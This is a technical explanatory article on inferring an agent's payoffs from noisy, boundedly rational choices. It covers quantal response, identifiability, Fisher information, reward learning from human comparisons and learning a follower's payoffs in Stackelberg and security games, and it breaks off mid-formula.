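# Recovering an Agent's Payoffs from Noisy, Boundedly Rational Behaviour

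## What does it mean to recover payoffs from noisy behaviour?

Observers can often see an agent's choices but not how much it values the outcomes. An online shop sees which items sell at which prices, a security agency sees which targets attackers pick, and an engineer sees how a person drives. Each would like to infer from these choices the numbers that the agent attaches to the outcomes. Economists call these numbers utilities, and machine-learning researchers call them rewards. "Payoff" is a neutral word for both, and the "learner" is whoever tries to infer the payoffs from behaviour.

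The simplest assumption a learner can make is that the agent always takes the action with the highest expected payoff, its best response. Real agents sometimes make mistakes, and several results suggest that a learner can infer more about payoffs from these agents than from agents that make none. If an agent makes mistakes that lose a lot of payoff less often than mistakes that lose a little, then the frequency of each mistake indicates how much payoff it loses, which a learner can't observe when the agent makes no mistakes.

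### The inverse problem

Game theory and planning theory normally derive behaviour from payoffs. The inverse problem is to infer payoffs from behaviour. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) frame this problem in terms of equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and ask which payoffs could have produced the observed play. Usually a great many could have, always including a payoff table filled with zeros, because if all outcomes are worth the same, anything the agent does is a best response.

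The same problem arises for a single agent that plans over many steps. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to extract a reward function from optimal behaviour. They named "degeneracy" as a key issue, meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

Ruling out the all-zero table by hand does not help much. Suppose an agent always chooses A from the options A, B and C. Payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 fit this behaviour, and so do payoffs of 3, 2.99 and −1000. The learner can conclude only that neither B nor C has a higher payoff than A. Barbara and colleagues give a small game in which a player always picks the second row while the opponent always picks the first column. This yields one inequality between two entries of the player's payoff table. If the player mixes between the rows instead, the inequality becomes an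 equality, because a perfectly rational player only mixes between actions that are equally good. But the proportions of the mixture give no further information about that player's own payoffs, since a 50–50 split and a 99–1 split imply the same equality.

The feasible set contains every payoff function that fits the observed behaviour and the learner's assumptions. Barbara and colleagues propose estimating the whole set and choosing from it later. Ng and Russell instead pick a payoff function that separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives as sharply as possible. This produces an answer, but the choice among feasible functions comes from the learner's rule rather than the agent's behaviour.

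### Quantal response

A noise model is an assumption about how payoffs turn into choice probabilities. The most common one is quantal response, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected payoff. Writing v(a) for the expected payoff of action a:

P(a) = exp(λ·v(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ·v(b))

The sum runs over all available actions, and the rationality parameter λ sets how sharply the probabilities follow the payoffs. Economists also call this model logit choice, and machine learning researchers call it Boltzmann rationality or softmax.

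Take three actions with payoffs A = 3, B = 2 and C = 0. The formula gives these choice frequencies:

| λ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 42.2% | 34.6% | 23.2% |
| 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.01% |
| infinity | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Now run the row for λ = 1 backwards. The agent picks A about 2.72 times as often as B, and the natural logarithm of 2.72 is 1, which is the payoff gap between them. It picks B about 7.39 times as often as C, and the logarithm of 7.39 is 2, again the gap. This works for any pair, because the sum in the denominator cancels:

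ln(P(a)/P(b)) = λ·(v(a) − v(b))

If B had been worth 1 instead of 2, the frequencies at λ = 1 would have been 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. A perfect maximiser would have picked A every time in both cases.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information ranks the options, while cardinal information also gives the size of the gaps between them, up to a choice of zero point and unit, as on a temperature scale. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with a chooser who faces four QR codes, with 229, 232, 242 and 248 black squares, and earns one euro for every black square in the code she picks.

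Given unlimited time, she counts the squares and takes the code with 248. If she is offered the codes two at a time, her choices reveal her whole ranking, but they would be the same if the best code beat the next by 60 squares instead of 6. Given no time, she goes by visual salience and her prior beliefs, so her choices carry no information about what she likes. If she has time to check four random squares in each code, she will sometimes choose wrongly, and she will confuse 248 with 242 more often than with 229. An analyst can therefore use her error rates to infer the sizes of the gaps.

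In this example, the payoffs are the values the chooser would settle on if she had time to find out. The analyst reconstructs them from choices she made before she knew them herself.

### Two readings of the formula

The quantal response formula has two standard derivations, which tell different stories about the agent.

In one, the agent perceives payoffs with error and takes whichever action looks best. It sees the payoff of action a as v(a) + ε(a)/λ, where each ε(a) is an independent random draw. If the draws come from the Gumbel distribution, under which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)), the choice frequencies match the formula exactly. For a given perceived value of a, the probability that every rival looks worse is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Multiplying this product by the density of a's perceived value and integrating over all possible values gives exp(λ·v(a))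 divided by the sum of exp(λ·v(b)) over all actions b.

There is some justification for choosing the Gumbel distribution. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) showed that several distributions of independent errors lead to the same formula when people only compare pairs, but only the Gumbel (there called the double exponential) still does when they also choose among triples. Yellott also gave a reason one might want the Gumbel. Someone who can have one drink from a table with a coffee, a tea and a milk should presumably choose coffee just as often when the table holds ten identical cups of each. Among models with independent, identically distributed errors, only the Gumbel guarantees this.

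The other derivation has no misperception in it. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, write the agent as choosing a whole set of probabilities y so as to maximise

λ·Σ y(a)·v(a) − Σ y(a)·ln y(a)

The left-hand sum is the expected payoff. The remaining term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the choice, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Setting the derivative to zero, subject to the probabilities adding to 1, gives ln y(a) = λ·v(a) + constant, which is the formula again. One can think of an agent that finds it hard to choose precisely and is only as precise as the stakes justify. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues credit Matějka and McKay with a version in which acquiring information about the options reduces the agent's net payoff by an amount measured by entropy.

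Both derivations give the same probabilities, so we cannot distinguish them from choice frequencies, and the learner's arithmetic is identical. The meaning of the recovered numbers is less settled. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, pointed out that one person who draws fresh tastes for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed tastes. The 70.5–25.9–3.5 split above could therefore come from one agent that errs, or from a population in which 70.5% of people like A best and nobody errs. In the population, the recovered payoffs are averages, and the "noise" is the variation between people.

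### The rationality parameter

At λ = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as λ goes to infinity it approaches best response. But λ has meaning only relative to the scale of the payoffs, because doubling every payoff and halving λ leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A learner who does not know λ can therefore recover only λ times each payoff difference. For example, the learner can find that the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, but not how big either gap is.

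Wu and colleagues take λ as given. They cite experiments with human subjects that put it at 7.6, or between 4 and 16, when payoffs run from 0 to 1. At 7.6, a person choosing between two options whose payoffs differ by 0.1 would take the better one about 68% of the time. With a difference of 0.5, that rises to about 98%.

It is doubtful that one such number can serve everywhere. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, see no reason in advance to expect that a λ which fits one experiment will fit another with different subjects and a different way of paying them. In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues the noise depends on how long the agent has to think, while the payoffs stay fixed. (Their λ is the inverse of the usual one: it measures noise, and a higher value means more errors.)

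### Identification and estimation

Identification is about whether unlimited data would determine the payoffs. It is easily confused with estimation, which concerns how well a learner can recover them from the data it has.

To study identification, we can assume that the learner knows the choice probabilities exactly, since, as McFadden notes, observed frequencies converge on them as the choices repeat. Even then, the learner cannot identify a best-responding agent's payoffs. Under quantal response with a known λ, the learner can calculate every payoff difference from the log-odds equation, and only a constant added to all the payoffs remains unidentified. For example, the learner cannot distinguish payoffs of 3, 2 and 0 from 103, 102 and 100. This does not affect predictions of this agent's choices, because it would behave the same way with either set.

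Estimates can still be poor when identification holds. At λ = 3 in the table, the agent picks C about once in 8,500 choices. A learner who watches a thousand choices will probably never see C chosen, and will conclude only that C is a good deal worse than the others. Unlimited data would determine that gap exactly, but a thousand choices give the learner roughly what a perfect maximiser's choices would have, plus a decent estimate of the gap between A and B.

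### Where the model came from

The exponential formula is older than any of the fields that now use it to infer payoffs. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled judgements between stimuli, such as which of two tones is louder, as comparisons between internal impressions with normally distributed noise. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce started instead from the observable choice probabilities, and took as an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not change when other options join the menu. If no option in a pair has zero probability, the axiom holds exactly when some numbers v(a) satisfy the exponential formula, and those numbers are unique up to an added constant.

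Luce's axiom also makes the model testable. With a single menu, the formula can fit any frequencies as long as none is zero, so the learner will recover payoffs whether or not the agent chooses that way. Choices from overlapping menus can show that the model is wrong, and sometimes do. In McFadden's example, people choose between a pony and a bicycle, which they like equally on average. If a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour, one would expect the pony to keep its half of the choices and the bicycles to take a quarter each, but Luce's axiom requires a third each. A learner who saw the expected shares and trusted the formula would conclude that the pony had become more valuable relative to the first bicycle, by ln 2 divided by λ, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

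Jacob Marschak, partly in work with H. D. Block, introduced Thurstone's and Luce's results to economists in 1960. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, developed the model as a practical statistical tool. Its best-known early trial was a forecast for BART, the San Francisco area's rail system, before it opened. McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips. His team inferred from individual travellers' choices how much they minded cost, waiting and so on, and predicted 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He adds that they were to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would take the bus. A forecast of behaviour can therefore be accurate even when the payoffs behind it are partly wrong.

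McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) extended quantal response to games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on what the others do, and the others err too. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player gives a quantal response to the others' actual, error-prone strategies. As the errors shrink, the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium. Goeree and colleagues analyse a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 4 or 5 units, depending on the other player's move. Standard theory predicts no cooperation. In the quantal response equilibrium at λ = 0.4, each player cooperates roughly 15% of the time. The payoffs come from an experiment in which subjects who met a new partner each round cooperated at rates of 10–20% in most rounds.

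Machine learning researchers adopted the same formula for inverse reinforcement learning, where the actions are steps in a plan and v(a) is the long-run value of taking a step. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this formula the most popular stochastic model in reward inference. Its two-option case, known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model, is also the usual way to learn rewards from human comparisons. A person says which of two outputs is better, and the learner looks for rewards whose differences explain how often people prefer each output.

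### The claim in its modern form

For most of this history, researchers added noise to their models because people behave noisily. The claim that noise might help a learner is more recent, at least as a formal result about games and planning. Wu and colleagues study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing it. They argue that a follower's errors give additional information about its payoffs, and that a leader can learn those payoffs more efficiently from a quantal-responding follower than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues argue that, in planning, an irrational person can convey more about their reward than a perfectly rational person could, provided the learner models the irrationality correctly.

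The two claims differ slightly. Wu and colleagues prove theirs for quantal response with a known λ, and only expect the message to apply to other kinds of bounded rationality. Chan and colleagues include systematic biases such as short-sightedness, under which the agent may not act randomly at all, so their claim depends entirely on the agent's behaviour being modelled correctly.

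## Why can mistakes reveal more than perfect choices?

The log-odds equation is simplest with two actions. If their expected payoffs differ by Δ, an agent that gives a quantal response picks the better one with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−λΔ))

Solving for the gap gives

Δ = ln(p/(1 − p))/λ

Suppose λ is 4. If the agent picks the better action 88% of the time, the payoff gap is 0.5, and if it does so 69% of the time, the gap is 0.2. A best responder would pick the better action every time in both cases.

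The size of the gap affects how often an agent makes mistakes, which a single choice can't show. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, reanalysed 31,854 choices in which 25 people judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing could compare the choices with the true gaps. One choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Two choices between the same pair give more information about the size of the gap, because they agree more often when the gap is large. In the example above, they would agree 79% of the time for a gap of 0.5 and 57% for a gap of 0.2.

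Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers typically contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no choice frequency from which to infer payoffs.

A learner can get around this if the payoffs of different options are related. *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012) studies a table of yes/no ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each film. Each answer depends on a hidden number, which is how much that user likes that film. In the simplest case, this is the product of one number for the user and one for the film. Without noise, the answers show only the signs of these products, so any other user and film numbers that gave the same signs would produce the same table. With noise, weak likes and dislikes flip more often than strong ones, so the flips along a row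 or column together indicate how strong the preferences in it are. Davenport and colleagues prove that a learner can then estimate the hidden numbers accurately in a large enough table, even if it sees each entry only once. They compare the effect to dithering, in which engineers add noise to a signal before rounding it.

### More than two actions

With any number of actions, taking the logarithm of the quantal response formula and rearranging gives

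v(a) = ln P(a)/λ + K

where K is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator, divided by λ. K depends on the payoffs themselves, so the learner can't calculate it from the choice frequencies. This is the common constant that even unlimited data leave open.

Counting gives the same result. The frequencies of n actions add up to 1, so only n − 1 of them are free to vary, and they determine n − 1 payoff gaps. The one remaining unknown is the constant added to all n payoffs.

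The learner can recover the payoffs on each menu only up to a constant, and each menu has its own. A learner who sees someone choose between two wines, and separately between a bus and a train, can work out the payoff gap within each pair but can't tell whether the person would rather have the better wine or the better ride. Seeing the person choose between one of the wines and one of the rides would let the learner compare all four options.

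The constant makes no difference to behaviour within a single menu, but it can matter a great deal when payoffs add up over time. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider an agent that loses 1 for every step it takes before reaching a goal. People compare short segments of behaviour, always of equal length. If the learner adds 2 to the reward for every step, both segments in each comparison gain the same amount, so the choice probabilities don't change. But each step now earns 1, and the best plan is to avoid the goal forever. Knox and colleagues found that, with both simulated and human preferences, the usual method performed very badly in small grid worlds of this kind unless they added a fix for the constant.

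### How much noise is best

More noise is not always better, since at λ = 0 the agent chooses at random and its choices carry no information about payoffs. The standard measure here is Fisher information, which is the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, i.e. how sharply the probability of the observed choice responds to the unknown number. When the agent picks the better action, the slope with respect to Δ is λ(1 − p). When it picks the worse one, the slope is −λp. Squaring these and weighting them by their probabilities gives

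I = λ²·p·(1 − p)

which is also the expression that Xing derives for a single comparison. After n independent choices, a good estimate of Δ has a standard error of about 1/√(n·I).

λ affects this in two opposite ways. A higher λ makes the log-odds respond more strongly to the gap, which is where λ² comes from. It also makes mistakes rarer, which shrinks p(1 − p). *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021), which studies the same formula as a model of games between players of different skill, shows that this factor is never larger than exp(−λΔ) (with λ set to 1 there). An exponential fall eventually beats a quadratic rise, so games between badly mismatched players carry almost no information about how far apart they are.

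For a fixed gap Δ, the information peaks where λΔ·tanh(λΔ/2) = 2, which gives λΔ ≈ 2.4. At that point, the agent picks the better action about 92% of the time.

The figures below come from the formula, not an experiment. They assume a gap of 0.5 and a learner who knows λ and wants a standard error of 0.05.

| λ | Agent picks the better action | Choices the learner must see | Expected mistakes among them |
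|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52.5% | 40,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 1,700 | 640 |
| 4.8 | 91.7% | 230 | 19 |
| 7.6 | 97.8% | 320 | 7 |
| 16 | 99.97% | 4,700 | 1.6 |

One of the previous section's estimates for human subjects, λ = 7.6, is not far from the best value. But the best λ depends on the gap, so no single value is best for an agent in general. For a gap of 0.1, the best λ would be 24.

The result in the last row looks better than it is. With 1.6 expected mistakes, about one learner in five would see none, and the log-odds formula would then return an infinite gap. If λ really is 16, such a learner can still set a lower bound of 0.46 on the gap, because with any smaller gap, 4,700 choices would contain at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. But the learner can't set an upper bound without seeing mistakes.

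Simulations also show that estimates are most accurate at moderate noise levels. Davenport and colleagues generated random tables of 500 rows and 500 columns, kept 15% of the yes/no answers, and tried to recover the hidden numbers at many noise levels. The errors were large at very low and high noise levels and smaller in between. When Wu and colleagues simulated followers in Stackelberg games with λ between 0.5 and 16, the estimates improved more slowly at the low end and varied more from game to game at the high end.

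If λ is fixed and the gap varies, λ²p(1 − p) is largest when the gap is zero, so a learner measures small gaps most precisely in absolute terms. Statisticians often say that close comparisons, with outcomes near 50–50, are the most informative, and in this sense they are. But a tiny gap is hard to measure relative to its size.

A learner who can choose the comparisons can often get more informative answers without any change in the agent. Suppose it wants to know how much a commuter values a saved minute, and can offer pairs of routes that differ by any number of minutes. The choice is nearly a coin toss when the routes differ by one minute, and the commuter always takes the faster route when they differ by an hour. The choice is most informative about the value of a minute when the difference is large enough that the commuter takes the faster route about 92% of the time. *Reviving The Classics*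 (2025), on choosing which answers of a language model to show to human judges, recommends pairs whose features differ a lot but whose outcome is not too close to certain. These aims conflict because larger differences in features tend to make the outcome more certain.

### What the errors have to depend on

Mistakes reveal the size of a payoff gap only if their frequency depends on that size. Suppose an agent picks the better of two actions 90% of the time whatever the stakes, perhaps because it sometimes presses the wrong button by accident. Its mistakes carry no information about the size of any gap. A learner who applied the log-odds formula with λ = 1 would estimate every gap at 2.2, however small or large it was, and more data would only make the learner more confident in those estimates.

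An epsilon-greedy agent picks the best action most of the time and otherwise picks at random, so its mistakes don't reveal how the inferior actions rank. Another agent's error rates might depend only on rank, so that it picks the second-best action 8% of the time and the third-best 2%. Its mistakes would reveal the whole ranking from a single menu, which a best responder's choices would not, but they wouldn't show how much better one action is than another.

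The Fisher information formula generalizes to these cases. If p is any smooth function of the gap Δ, the information is the squared slope of p with respect to Δ, divided by p(1 − p). For the agent with the slipping finger, the slope is zero, so the information is too. Davenport and colleagues include the inverse of this quantity in their error bound to measure how flat the response is, and they note that magnitudes cannot be recovered from a perfectly flat response.

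So the error rate has to change with the payoffs, and the learner has to know how. The learner can invert any known curve that keeps rising, not only the logistic one, and Davenport and colleagues also prove their results for normally distributed noise. But different curves turn the same frequencies into different payoff gaps, so a learner that doesn't know the noise distribution can get the gaps wrong. If it knows the curve is logistic but doesn't know λ, it can recover only the ratios between gaps.

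The curve may also include a bias. In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, the log-odds are the payoff gap divided by the noise, plus a term for habit, memory or anything else that favours an option before the chooser has thought about it. A learner who ignored that term would mistake habit for liking, so the researchers remove it by subtracting the log-odds of choices made with no time to think from the log-odds after deliberation.

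Finally, the agent has to pick every action sometimes. Quantal response guarantees this in theory, but other kinds of noise do not. An agent that misjudges each payoff by at most 0.1 never makes a mistake when the gap between two payoffs is larger than 0.2, so the learner can find out only that such a gap is larger than 0.2.

Whitfill and Slocum doubt that human comparisons of chatbot answers meet these conditions. In one of their examples, two answers differ only in that one has an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. People would pick the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so a learner using the Bradley–Terry model would conclude that the two improvements matter equally.

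This may just be saturation. At λΔ = 7 a mistake happens about once in 1,100 choices, and at twice that gap about once in 1.2 million, so the frequencies differ, but nobody will ever collect enough data to notice. Alternatively, people's error rates may depend on how easy a difference is to spot rather than on how much it matters, in which case even unlimited data would not help. The second explanation is more damaging, and it seems closer to what happens with spelling mistakes.

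Xing describes the opposite case, in which an important difference is so hard to spot that people split 50–50 between the two options. If their attention to the difference is zero, their choices are as unpredictable as possible but carry no information about payoffs. A learner who trusts the formula would conclude that the options are equally good.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected such figures for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The test somewhat favours the first model, since only it had trained on the kind of number being predicted, but the result suggests that the choices did not fully capture how strongly people preferred one answer to the other.

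### Ordering sources of data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides a precise sense in which noisy data can be better than clean data. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward function R and returns what the learner would observe with unlimited data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of this data can separate R₁ from R₂. Each source therefore sorts all possible reward functions into groups whose members its data cannot distinguish.

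A data source f is no more ambiguous than a source g if any two reward functions that f cannot distinguish are also indistinguishable under g. It is strictly less ambiguous if f also distinguishes some pair that g cannot. The same test applies to uses of the data. If the learner needs a reward function to compute a plan, the data are good enough when any two reward functions they cannot distinguish lead to the same plan.

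They apply this to a person who compares fragments of behaviour, where a fragment's payoff is the discounted sum of its rewards. One version of the person always prefers the fragment with the higher payoff. The other makes Boltzmann errors (a quantal response) with a known λ. Given the noisy person's choice probabilities, the learner can reconstruct the noiseless answers by checking which fragment is chosen more than half the time, so the noisy comparisons are no more ambiguous than the noiseless ones. They are also strictly less ambiguous, because doubling every reward changes the noisy frequencies but doesn't change any noiseless answers.

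How much more the learner finds out from noisy comparisons than from noiseless ones depends on the environment. From unlimited noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, it recovers the reward for every possible step exactly. This includes the constant, because one of the fragments is empty and has a payoff of zero by definition, so comparing a single step with it measures the reward for that step. For noiseless comparisons, Skalse and colleagues prove only upper and lower bounds on what the learner finds out, and show that some environments reach each bound. The lower bound is the order of the rewards and which of them are positive, and the upper bound is everything except the overall scale.

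At the second extreme, a learner who does not know λ can't recover the overall scale from noisy comparisons either, so the whole advantage of noise in those environments comes from knowing λ in advance.

Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies very heavily on the exact structure of the noise and on unlimited data, and that many other kinds of noise, such as that of the agent with the slipping finger, would not reveal cardinal information. Normally distributed errors of known size would, because their frequency also depends on the gap. The result needs a known link between errors and stakes, and Boltzmann noise is one way to provide it.

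### What noiseless preferences can identify

Knox and colleagues show that ordinal information can be insufficient even for a learner that only needs to choose the right action. In their example, a safe action always yields 0, and a risky one yields either a prize or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should take it only in the first case. A person who compares the outcomes without error ranks the prize above 0 and 0 above −10 in both cases, so the learner could not determine which action is better even from infinitely many comparisons.

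Quantal errors would reveal whether the prize is 11 or 9, though perhaps slowly. At λ = 1, the person would mistakenly choose 0 over the prize about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. At λ = 0.24, which suits gaps of around 10, these mistakes would occur 6.7% and 10.3% of the time. The learner would not need the formula, only to check whether the person wrongly rejects the prize less often than they wrongly accept the loss. This works for any noise in which larger gaps produce fewer errors.

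The problem can arise even without chance. Suppose an agent can leave a room immediately for a penalty of 4, or take a two-step route out. If each step on the route has a penalty of 1, the agent should take the route, but if each has a penalty of 3, it should leave immediately. Someone who compares single steps without error will prefer a step on the route to the immediate exit in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to build such an example for segments of any fixed length.

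They also show that noiseless preferences can be enough if people judge segments by regret instead of the sum of rewards. Regret measures how much expected payoff the actions in a segment give up compared with the best actions available. With a prize of 11, a person who judges by regret prefers the risky action to the safe one even when it happens to lose, while with a prize of 9 they prefer the safe action. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences, noisy or not, lead the learner to a reward function with the same optimal plans as the true one.

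That falls short of recovering the payoffs. Without noise, prizes of 11 and 50 produce the same preferences in this example, because the risky action is right in both cases. The model also assumes that people can recognise the best decision when they see it, so it relies on them to solve part of the learner's problem.

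## How can a leader learn a follower's payoffs from its mistakes?

The leader in a Stackelberg game can commit to a mixed strategy, assigning a probability to each of its actions. Security agencies use this model to plan patrols. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, 2009) reports that Los Angeles International Airport used it to randomise its road checkpoints. An attacker could find out how often the police check each road, but not where they will be today.

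A small game from the same work shows why the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the follower's.

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays U | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Leader plays D | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the leader plays U with probability p, the follower expects p from L and 1 − p from R. A best responder plays R as long as p is at most ½ (by convention, it breaks ties in the leader's favour). The leader earns 3 + p when the follower plays R, so it should commit to p = ½ and earn 3.5. If both players moved at the same time, it would get only 2. But a leader who doesn't know the follower's payoffs wouldn't know that the follower switches at ½.

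### A follower that never errs

Each follower action has a region of commitments to which it is the best response. The regions are convex and have flat walls, because expected payoffs are linear in the leader's probabilities. On a wall, the follower is indifferent between two actions. Once the leader knows all the walls, it can find the best commitment in each region by linear programming and pick the best of these.

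The algorithm of Letchford and colleagues tries random commitments until it has observed every follower action with a large enough region. It then repeatedly halves the line between two commitments that led to different responses until it finds a point on a wall. In a game with m leader actions, m suitable points determine the whole wall. With n follower actions and L bits of precision, finding all the walls takes on the order of m·n²·L queries, which is manageable.

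The random search at the start can take much longer. If the smallest region fills a fraction V of the space, the search needs about (n log n)/V queries. *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) points out that 1/V can be as large as 2^(mL). The paper's algorithm instead tests the corners of the regions it has mapped so far. If the follower gives the same response at every corner of a convex region, no other action can have a region inside it. The number of corners doesn't depend on the precision, but it can grow exponentially if m and n grow together.

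They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. In their hardest game, the follower has a special action that is its best response only if the leader spreads its probability almost evenly over one particular half of its actions, and the leader doesn't know which half. Each unsuccessful query rules out at most one candidate, and there are 184,756 candidates if the leader has 20 actions and about 138 billion if it has 40. The special action can be worth any amount to the leader, so the leader can't give up the search.

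Peng and colleagues' algorithm also assumes that the leader decides how the follower breaks ties and that no two walls coincide. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) points out both assumptions.

The walls contain some cardinal information. In the game above, the switch at ½ shows that the follower loses as much by playing R against U as by playing L against D, but not how large these losses are. An action that is never a best response has no region, so the leader learns only that, whatever the leader plays, some other action is at least as good.

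### Three strategies in security games

Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues (2016), in *Three Strategies to Success*, studied attackers who make mistakes. A defender protects each of n targets with some probability, called the target's coverage, and the attacker chooses a target by quantal response. The attacker's payoff from attacking target t is w·x + c, where x is the target's coverage, c is the payoff when nobody guards it, and w is the change in payoff as coverage rises from 0 to 1. Both w and c differ between targets, and they already include the rationality parameter.

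For each commitment, the log-odds of an attack on each other target versus the last one give the defender n − 1 equations. There are 2n unknown payoffs, but one can be set to zero because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the log-odds, which leaves 2n − 1 unknowns. Two commitments give 2n − 2 equations, which is one too few, but three give 3n − 3, which is enough.

The three commitments must differ enough from each other. For every target except the last, if we plot its coverage against the last target's coverage, with one point per commitment, the three points must not lie on a line. The closer they are to lying on a line, the more attacks the defender must observe.

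Haghtalab and colleagues note that noise in an attacker's behaviour can help the defender learn, though one would expect it to make learning harder. If the defender repeats a single strategy, a noisy attacker will eventually attack every target, whereas a perfectly rational one keeps attacking its favourite. The defender can also use old records, and doesn't need to try out bad strategies.

In simulations with 8 to 16 targets, the predicted attack probabilities were off by at most about 0.02 once the defender had seen more than 2,000 attacks per strategy. The researchers also used data from 30 games in which people played the attacker. Each game had five defender strategies and only 30–50 attacks. Learning from the three most different strategies gave better predictions than learning from the three most similar ones in 26 of the 30 games. This result supports the advice to use different strategies,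 but it does not show that the recovered payoffs were right, because nobody knew these people's true payoffs.

### The dominated action

Wu and colleagues extended the idea to all finite Stackelberg games, where the follower's payoff for each pair of actions can be any number from 0 to 1. They start with this game:

| | Follower plays j₁ | Follower plays j₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays i₁ | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
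| Leader plays i₂ | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

The follower always gets 0.1 more from j₂, so a best responder never plays j₁. The leader should then play i₂ and earn 1.1. It will never find out how bad j₁ is for the follower, but it can choose i₂ without knowing this.

If the follower gives a quantal response with λ = 8, it plays j₁ with probability 1/(1 + e^0.8), or about 31% of the time. The log-odds against j₁ are 0.8, and dividing by 8 gives the payoff gap of 0.1. The leader would need to see roughly 730 responses to estimate this gap with a standard error of 0.01.

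The leader's best choice also changes, because playing i₂ now earns it about −29.9 on average, while playing i₁ earns about 31.6. i₁ is better for any λ below about 69, the value at which the follower plays j₁ only once in a thousand times. Wu and colleagues recommend a mixed strategy that gives i₁ some probability. Against a follower known to have λ = 8, the leader does best by always playing i₁. If the follower is perfectly rational instead, this choice lowers the leader's payoff by only 0.2.

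The leader can observe that the follower plays j₁ 31% of the time without knowing the follower's payoffs. The payoffs become useful when the leader wants to predict how the follower will respond to a commitment the leader hasn't tried.

### Why m commitments are enough

Suppose for now that the leader can see the follower's exact response probabilities. Let V be the follower's payoff table, with a row for each leader action and a column for each follower action. If the leader commits to probabilities x₁, …, x_m, the logarithm of the quantal response formula gives

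ln y(j) = λ·(x₁V₁ⱼ + … + x_mV_mⱼ) − k

where y(j) is the probability that the follower plays j, and k is the same for every j. Now let the leader make m different commitments. Writing them as the rows of a square matrix X, and the response probabilities as the rows of Y, we get

λ·X·V = ln Y + k·1ᵀ

where k is now a column of m unknown constants and 1ᵀ is a row of n ones. If the commitments are linearly independent, meaning that no commitment is a weighted combination of the others, X has an inverse and

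V = (1/λ)·X⁻¹·ln Y + (1/λ)·X⁻¹·k·1ᵀ

The leader doesn't know the last term. But this term adds the same number to every entry in a row, like a bonus that depends only on what the leader did, so it can't affect the follower's choice. Whatever value the leader picks for k, the resulting payoff table correctly predicts the follower's response to every commitment, including those the leader has never tried. This is true whether the follower later gives a quantal response or a best response.

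The leader generally needs at least m commitments, because each one gives n − 1 equations and there are m(n − 1) payoff differences to find. This minimum doesn't depend on the number of follower actions, since every commitment gives a response probability for each action.

In the first game, suppose the follower has λ = 2. It plays L 88% of the time when the leader always plays U, and R 88% of the time when the leader always plays D. The follower's payoff gap between L and R is therefore 1 in both cases. From this, the leader can work out that the follower would be indifferent at 50–50, without ever playing a mixed strategy. If the follower always best-responded, the same two commitments would show only that it switches when the leader's probability of playing U is somewhere between 0 and 1.

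### When the leader sees only actions

In practice, the leader sees one action at a time and has to estimate the probabilities by counting. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of responses it needs is of order

m·log(mn/δ) / (ρ·ε²)

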